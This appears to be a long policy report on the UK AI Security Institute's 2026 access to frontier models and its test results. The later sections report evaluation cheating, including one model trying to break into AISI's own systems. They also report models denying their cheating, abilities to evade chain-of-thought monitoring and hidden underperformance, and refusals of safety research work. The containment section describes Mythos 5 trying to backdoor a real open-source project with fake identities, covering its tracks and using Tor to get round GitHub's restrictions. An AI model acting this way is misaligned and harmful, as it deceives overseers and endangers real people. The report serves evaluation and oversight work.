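AISI's access to Mythos Preview in April showed how much a voluntary relationship could achieve. Two months later, the Trump administration temporarily blocked foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that US officials feared users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the evidence showed only a narrow weakness. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption for Britain, but one source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

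The September interruption was different because it affected AISI's testing in particular, and because the White House made a request rather than imposing export controls.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Did AISI get it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

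Only the first two rows are confirmed. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said that the institute had tested Astra before release and acknowledged that it had not received Mythos 5.1 (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the White House's request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

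Losing early access to Mythos 5.1 was probably the most serious of these. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that it had relaxed safeguards. Anthropic gave the model only to approved partners, so AISI couldn't just open an account at launch. If the other three models were on general sale from 22 September, AISI could have tested the ordinary versions from that day, though too late for its findings to affect the launch.

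### What each side said

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy from the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

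The security argument has some merit, because if a new model can find unrepaired weaknesses, the government whose networks are most exposed has good reason to see it first. But AISI is a small group of government testers in an allied country, and sharing a model with them is much less risky than releasing it to customers. The claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with Astra, which AISI tested before OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI may have shared Astra before the request arrived, or US agencies may have finished with it first.

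When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that the company had not explained AISI's exclusion or linked it to AISI's July findings about the previous Mythos model. After Politico's story, Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported no immediate response from either company or the White House.

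A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, but the government was more guarded in public. The Cabinet Office had already responded to the news about Mythos 5.1 by saying that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic, and de Zoete said that AISI had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". AISI depends on companies' goodwill, so it can hardly complain about them in public, even when one of them has just left it out.

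The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), it followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports of the request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), was more cautious, reporting that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On that account, the White House had withdrawn its objection, but each company could still decide whether to grant access.

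The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's exclusion from Anthropic's newest model lasted longer. It began no later than 1 September, when Mythos 5.1 launched, 40 days before the reversal was reported. Butcher writes that Anthropic restricted the model because of the White House's instruction. If so, Anthropic must have known what the White House wanted more than three weeks before the public did.

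Even a short delay can hold up much of a testing body's work. In forty days, AISI could have finished its automated tests and most of the manual follow-up. A permanent rule that US agencies review models first would also make AISI depend on how quickly they work. CAISI would presumably do some of the reviewing, and The New York Times reported that it was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, so AISI could end up waiting for a much smaller organisation.

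### The argument for a legal right

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the episode that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. A law could require developers to let AISI test any sufficiently capable model before offering it in Britain. It could also settle the questions the public agreements leave open, such as the minimum time for testing and whether developers must supply a version without safeguards.

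The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, was already making this case in 2024. It criticised the arrangement that let companies decide whether and how the government could test their models, and called for legal powers to obtain access and information. It also wanted the authorities to be able to delay or block a release, as a medicines regulator can keep an unsafe drug off the market. It argued that testing a model on its own reveals only part of the risk, because much depends on the products companies build with it.

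Parliament could adopt either a right to test models or a power to block their release without adopting the other. The power to block would make AISI, or a regulator working with it, responsible for deciding which models are safe enough to sell. DSIT rejected that role for AISI in 2023, partly because the tests weren't reliable enough to prove a model safe. A right to test would require much less scientific certainty, because AISI would only have to report what it found.

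A legal right to access could also make AISI more independent, because companies would have less power to retaliate against critical reports. Under the voluntary system, a company that dislikes a report can give AISI less access next time, and AISI's staff know it. There is no public evidence that this has softened their findings.

### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to how much companies have shared. Anthropic, for example, told AISI's testers about known weaknesses in its safeguards. Few companies would be eager to disclose such weaknesses to a regulator that could fine them. A company forced by law to share information might have its lawyers approve every document and provide only what the law required.

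Britain's air accident investigators can compel people to provide evidence, but their job is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the law limits how others may use some of the evidence they collect. Parliament could give AISI a right to test models, with similar protections for what companies disclose. Companies could still offer more access than the law required, as they do now.

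Speed is another argument for voluntary access. AISI was testing unreleased models within about a year of the first promises, and Parliament could easily have spent that long just passing a bill. A law written in 2023, before agents and cyber ranges made much longer tests necessary, might also have defined access as permission to ask a chatbot questions. Still, Parliament could leave the technical details to regulations that ministers can update, and companies could keep cooperating while it debated the law.

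Companies also have reasons to cooperate. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks need expertise that bodies such as AISI and CAISI and their partner agencies "uniquely" hold. Companies that take part get a free test by people with access to secret intelligence, and they can tell customers about it. This gives a competent tester some bargaining power even without a law requiring companies to give access. A government that has only just hired its first few researchers has much less, and AISI's own bargaining power could shrink as the American tests improve.

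### Whether a law would have helped in September

The September interruption is weaker evidence for a British law than it first appears, because the obstacle was the companies' own government. How much a legal right to access would have helped depends on what the US government did and where the companies wanted to sell their models.

A law might have made a difference for a model on sale in Britain. A company with a legal duty to AISI would have had good reason to refuse the White House's request or negotiate an exception. Otherwise it would have had to delay its British launch, losing money and denying British customers the model.

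A law that applied to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Parliament could write a broader law covering any developer with an office or customers in Britain, but it would be difficult to enforce on a model kept in the United States. If the US government imposed formal export controls, as it did in June, a company could not obey both countries, and it would almost certainly obey the one where it has its headquarters and most of its computers.

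A British law would therefore protect AISI less well against a determined American government than against a reluctant company. An agreement between the two governments would probably be more useful when the American government is the obstacle. The 2024 agreement covered cooperation between their institutes but did not prevent the White House from asking companies to leave AISI out. A stronger version could let both institutes test a model at the same time, or set a deadline after which AISI could start even if the American review was unfinished.

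Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also depend less on early access. They want it to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and they argue that it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This work would make AISI more useful during another interruption, but it would not show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

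### Bills in Parliament

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later said the government would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into law, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026.

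The government has concentrated on other measures. In October 2026 it planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure, such as power companies, would face stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher. Those rules would not give AISI the right to test models. Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had promised to seek common international safety standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

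Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made a more drastic proposal. Jones reported that Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain. Ministers would also have to track and limit technologies that might lead to it, and they would probably need some power to inspect unreleased models to do so. But this is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support.

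## What the tests found and what changed as a result

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, and in 2026 it published scores for at least ten models by name. These counts are of little use in judging how useful the tests were, because AISI may find nothing that the developer didn't already know, or it may find a serious weakness that the developer doesn't fix. There is plenty of public evidence that AISI has found weaknesses in models, but much less that developers changed anything because of AISI, and most of that comes from the developers.

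| Model | Results published | Did AISI test it before release? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several unnamed models | May 2024 | No | Safeguards were easy to break |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | Yes | Joint test with the US institute |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | Joint test with the US institute |
| More than 30 models | December 2025 | Some of them | Fast progress, and weaknesses in every model's safeguards |
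| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Never generally released | Finished a 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Not clear | Finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No, but before the planned release of its weights | Well behind the best American models at hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | Has abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
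| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Yes | Broke into a well-defended simulated network in 12 of 12 runs |

### The first results, in 2024

AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, how well models worked as agents, and how strong their safeguards were. The models were already publicly available. AISI identified them by colour, so readers could not tell whose model had done worst.

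Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart issued two joint reports that named the models tested. The two institutes tested each model before its release, but published the results about four weeks after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1. Neither report judged whether the model was safe to release.

### Two years of trends

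AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, gave the first public overview of its results. For most tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best score achieved so far.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | 42% solved |
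| Tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% solved in 2023 | 60% solved |
| Open questions in biology | About 40% below experts' score in 2022 | About 60% above experts' score |

The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds, because people with PhDs scored 38% on these questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. Models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to put a whole plasmid together. The self-replication tests were simplified, and AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to.

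AISI's estimate of the hacking trend went out of date fastest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revised rate multiplies task length by almost six in a year, rather than 2.8, so anyone who planned for 2026 using the December report would have expected far too little progress.

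### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once inside. But the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack a well-defended system, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported.

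OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. AISI gave it 95 shorter hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level it solved 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few tasks, the 2.8-point gap between the top two may be luck, but their lead over the other two is much less likely to be.

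A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The same article lists three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, one more than the earlier count.

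Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates precisely. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten fit any true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten fit anything from about 31% to 83%. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be chance. The results still show that a model can finish the attack, which matters more for security because a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

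AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its developer, Moonshot AI, launched it on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and at attacking the simulated corporate network. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI published its results a few days before that, the last point at which they could have affected the decision, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

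Kimi K3's result was reassuring, but it may not remain so for long. Earlier that month, AISI had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned that this estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, the safeguards on a closed model may delay misuse by only a few months, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model they run themselves.

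### GPT-6 Astra

AISI had GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. One question it investigated was whether people could supervise the model by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes a summary of AISI's findings:

- Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, with a 50% success rate. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was under four minutes.
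- When AISI told Astra to follow a rule about how it wrote its reasoning, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models, though people could generally still follow it.
- Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that users are supposed to see were missing in long hacking tests.

A model is harder to supervise when it can do more without writing down its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI did not test whether Astra could do so and made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall. AISI also had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, where monitoring matters most. Some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the 31-minute figure too high.

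AISI's next result on Astra came 25 days after the release. In simulations, the model made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Before the launch, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

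Both results can be right, because AISI and OpenAI tested different situations. On 9 September OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not prove Astra was reliable in other situations. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have had too favourable a view of the model, which is a strong argument for a second tester. The argument would be stronger if AISI had finished its test before the launch.

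### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges to test models against better-defended networks. The hardest is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

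AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with no deliberately planted route. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI tells it only the goal.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
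| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them in experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra's score leaves out runs that did not finish, so its real success rate is lower than 100% if the model got stuck in any of them.

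AISI gave many reasons to interpret these results cautiously, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The developer's hacking safeguards were off. The range had automatic protection software but no security staff, and a real security team might have noticed the intruder and cut it off within 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test provides little evidence about that stage of an attack. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

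The tests may also have understated what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled human guiding the model might have produced faster attacks. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, the change since April is large. In April, AISI could say only that a model might break into a weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models had repeatedly broken into one designed to keep them out.

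### What developers changed

DSIT reports in its accounts that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show whether any were fixed, and it depends on whether ten similar ways of tricking a chatbot count as one vulnerability or ten.

The best evidence of repairs is in the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in September 2025 of their work with AISI. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned its safeguards against that whole class of attack rather than just blocking the one example. Anthropic was describing work with both AISI and CAISI, so AISI's share of the credit is unclear. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained the filters that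 detect dangerous requests.

Both companies had reason to present the collaboration as productive, since it makes them look responsible. But they also had to admit that outsiders had broken their safeguards, and they described specific repairs, so their claims are fairly credible. It is harder to know whether they would have made the repairs anyway, since their own testers, or others they hire, might have found the same weaknesses a month later.

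All these changes were to safeguards. A company can retrain a filter in days without changing the model, so acting on AISI's report costs little. When AISI finds that a model is very good at hacking, there is no comparable fix. The company can restrict access to the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay the release, but these all cost much more, and there is far less evidence that AISI has led companies to take any of these steps.

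Zero Energy is an example. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", when it launched the model. Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported the rating. AISI's confirmation is useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have to take OpenAI's word for it, but it gave OpenAI no new reason to act. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published AISI's findings about monitoring but described no change in response, even to the missing summaries, which sound like the easiest problem to fix.

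People other than the developers also act on AISI's results. After the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. This may be the most valuable use of government tests of AI hacking, because companies and hospitals can fix their own systems whatever the AI developers decide. There are no public figures on how many have done so.

### Whether AISI has delayed a release

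There appears to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's findings.

OpenAI attributed its delay of GPT-6 Astra to its own assessments. In August 2026 it wrote that its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents running an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also cited its own fears about hacking as the reason for not releasing Mythos Preview to the public.

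AISI may have influenced either decision in private, but a developer can test a model throughout training and usually knows about a dangerous ability before any outsider does. AISI's timetable also leaves little room for a delay. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. If AISI had found something alarming on the last day, OpenAI would have had to decide quickly whether to postpone a launch it had already prepared.

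This is not a failure by the standards DSIT set in 2023, which left release decisions to the developers. But it does mean that nobody should count on AISI to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Cheating

A hacking test is meant to measure whether a model can break into a particular system, but the model may get the answer in some other way. AISI calls it cheating when a model breaks the rules of a task or goes outside its limits to reach the goal, though the term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it examined had tried to cheat.

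AISI used another AI model to search the full record of each run for cheating. It examined 475 runs per model, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That is an average of 11%, or about 260 of the 2,375 runs. The real rates may be higher because the monitor could have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the differences depend largely on how each company trains its models.

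One model received a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually tried to get into AISI's testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

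Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing a capability result. They know of no published score that was inflated by cheating, though they may have missed some. According to AISI, cheating did significantly affect the non-profit METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Checking also takes time. At the average rate, 475 runs of a new model would include about 52 with attempted cheating. Someone would have to work out whether the cheating affected the score in each of those runs, possibly in the few days before a release.

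### Models that suspect a test

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

The figure leaves AISI with very few runs to compare with the rest. In 1,000 runs, there would be only about 40 in which the model didn't raise the possibility that it was being tested. If the model misbehaved in 1% of runs when it suspected nothing, there would be a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40. The model may also have recognised the test in some of them without writing that it had. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested whenever it considered the possibility, or that it behaved better as a result.

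This affects how reassuring AISI's earlier alignment results are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set up four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. However, that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, which left the testers without evidence of what the models would have done if they had accepted the work.

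Ability is harder to fake than good behaviour, but a model can hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. In 2025 AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it on their own. OpenAI repeated the exercise with GPT-6 Astra, which was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it secretly underperformed.

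A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, as long as someone has checked for cheating. Zero Energy is convincing partly because two models kept succeeding. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failures had been the only result, readers would have found it much harder to tell whether the network was secure, the scaffold was poor or the model had made no serious attempt.

### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

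AISI now publishes far more about individual models than it used to. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries in its list of blog posts named only five. The Trends Report combined results across models and, according to AISI, was not meant to compare particular models or developers. Since April 2026, AISI has published scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side.

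The AI Security Institute says it publishes partly to improve public understanding. It withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and of its methods so that nobody can manipulate the results. These are good reasons for withholding details, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus would also be a guide to the hardest steps, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to answer them badly. A jailbreak also has to stay private for a while if the model's developer has not fixed it yet.

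The drawback of private testing is that outsiders have to trust AISI. They can't repeat its tests, check its marking or see which results it left out. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were reassuring, alarming or unfinished. Sometimes the developer also decides what the public sees. OpenAI included AISI's unflattering findings about monitoring GPT-6 Astra in its own document, but another company might have left them out.

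Joint tests help a little, because two governments are less likely to make the same mistake, but both keep the same kinds of secrets. AISI could do more by publishing, for each developer, how many vulnerabilities it had reported, how many the developer had fixed and how long the fixes took. This would help attackers very little, and it would let the public judge, without relying on what the companies choose to say, whether AISI's tests make models safer.

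## Containing the models under test: the incident reported in August 2026

Testing a dangerous ability can cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. To learn how well a model can hack, testers give it hacking tools, switch off some of its safeguards and tell it to break into something. If the model has an internet connection, the programs it runs can reach other people's computers.

Containment means preventing a test from affecting anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explained in August 2025 that when a model uses a tool, for instance to write code, the action takes place in a sandbox. Testers also need limits on internet use, monitoring, and a quick way to stop a run.

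Ordinary information security mostly keeps intruders out, so an institute could be very good at it and still let an agent write to a stranger. Testers also have to protect developers' secrets, since anyone who steals a tester's password may get into an unreleased model. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, published a report on this problem. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, it found that evaluators might keep their access indefinitely after they stopped needing it, because there was no standard procedure for revoking it. This matters for AISI because it hires senior staff on two-year contracts.

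### What happened in July

On 4 August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 10 of 122 test runs an agent had taken action against real people and organisations. The runs took place in late July, when AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the ranges, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data on the simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

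| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so if each run were isolated, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

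In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

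The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first unsanctioned action. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself, so an agent that hadn't used Tor might have carried on for longer.

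AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some of the actions had limited effects outside the test. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. "No harm" is slightly generous, since the maintainer had to deal with a group of invented people and GitHub had to help clean up afterwards. AISI also conceded that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

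None of the agents escaped from the sandbox or tried to. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems throughout, and the agents acted only through a connection that AISI had deliberately given them.

### Why the agents did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or told them not to. AISI had not thought a prohibition clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent exceeded those limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

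In August AISI could not say when, or whether, Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. It followed up on 23 October with an investigation of the model's alignment (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in simulations and questioned the model about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

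Testers can't contain a model just by explaining the rules if it can say that an attack would hurt people and then attack anyway. The finding also weakens the excuse that the model thought it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may be more aware that they are in a test. If test awareness explains it, a tester who relaxed the controls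 because of good results could easily repeat the July incident.

### The pause and the security changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Several of its teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation work.

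The most direct change was to internet access. AISI's cyber ranges now have finer controls over which connections an agent can make, and staff must justify giving an agent any access. This makes tests safer but possibly less realistic. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. A tester could let an agent download tools from approved sites and block everything else, but GitHub is both a source of tools and a place to contact strangers. If the controls are too strict, the model may fail because it lacks a tool that any criminal could download, and its score will be too low.

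AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task while an evaluation is running. In July, this might have stopped the worst attempt in its first hour instead of its thirty-fourth. But the monitor has to recognise that an action is out of bounds, which is difficult when the task itself involves hacking.

The other change was to the design of the tests. AISI now assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task, and it limits in advance what the model could do. Staff also check that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it in the intended way. These checks probably take the least work of the new measures, and they would have caught the faulty prompts.

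Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives similar advice and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends using passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. The shutdown was the part of AISI's containment that worked well in July.

AISI described the October changes as only the first phase, and it referred to "most" evaluation work, not all. In August it had also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour and to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. METR is a sensible choice because it runs such tests itself, though it isn't a complete outsider, since it was an early partner of the Taskforce.

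The audit may matter more than the review, because open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the incident. Earlier agents therefore had the same opportunity, and the general monitoring would not necessarily have caught an agent that took it without using Tor.

### Whether AISI had outgrown its security

AISI may have grown faster than its security. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had also had warnings. In April, according to AISI, an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's countermeasures. Four days before the first unsanctioned action in July, AISI published its study of cheating, in which a model had tried to get into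 its testing systems from outside.

But AISI had been working on containment. In March it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in early July it reported using AI models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Much of this work prepared for a model breaking out of its sandbox or attacking AISI, neither of which the agents did in July.

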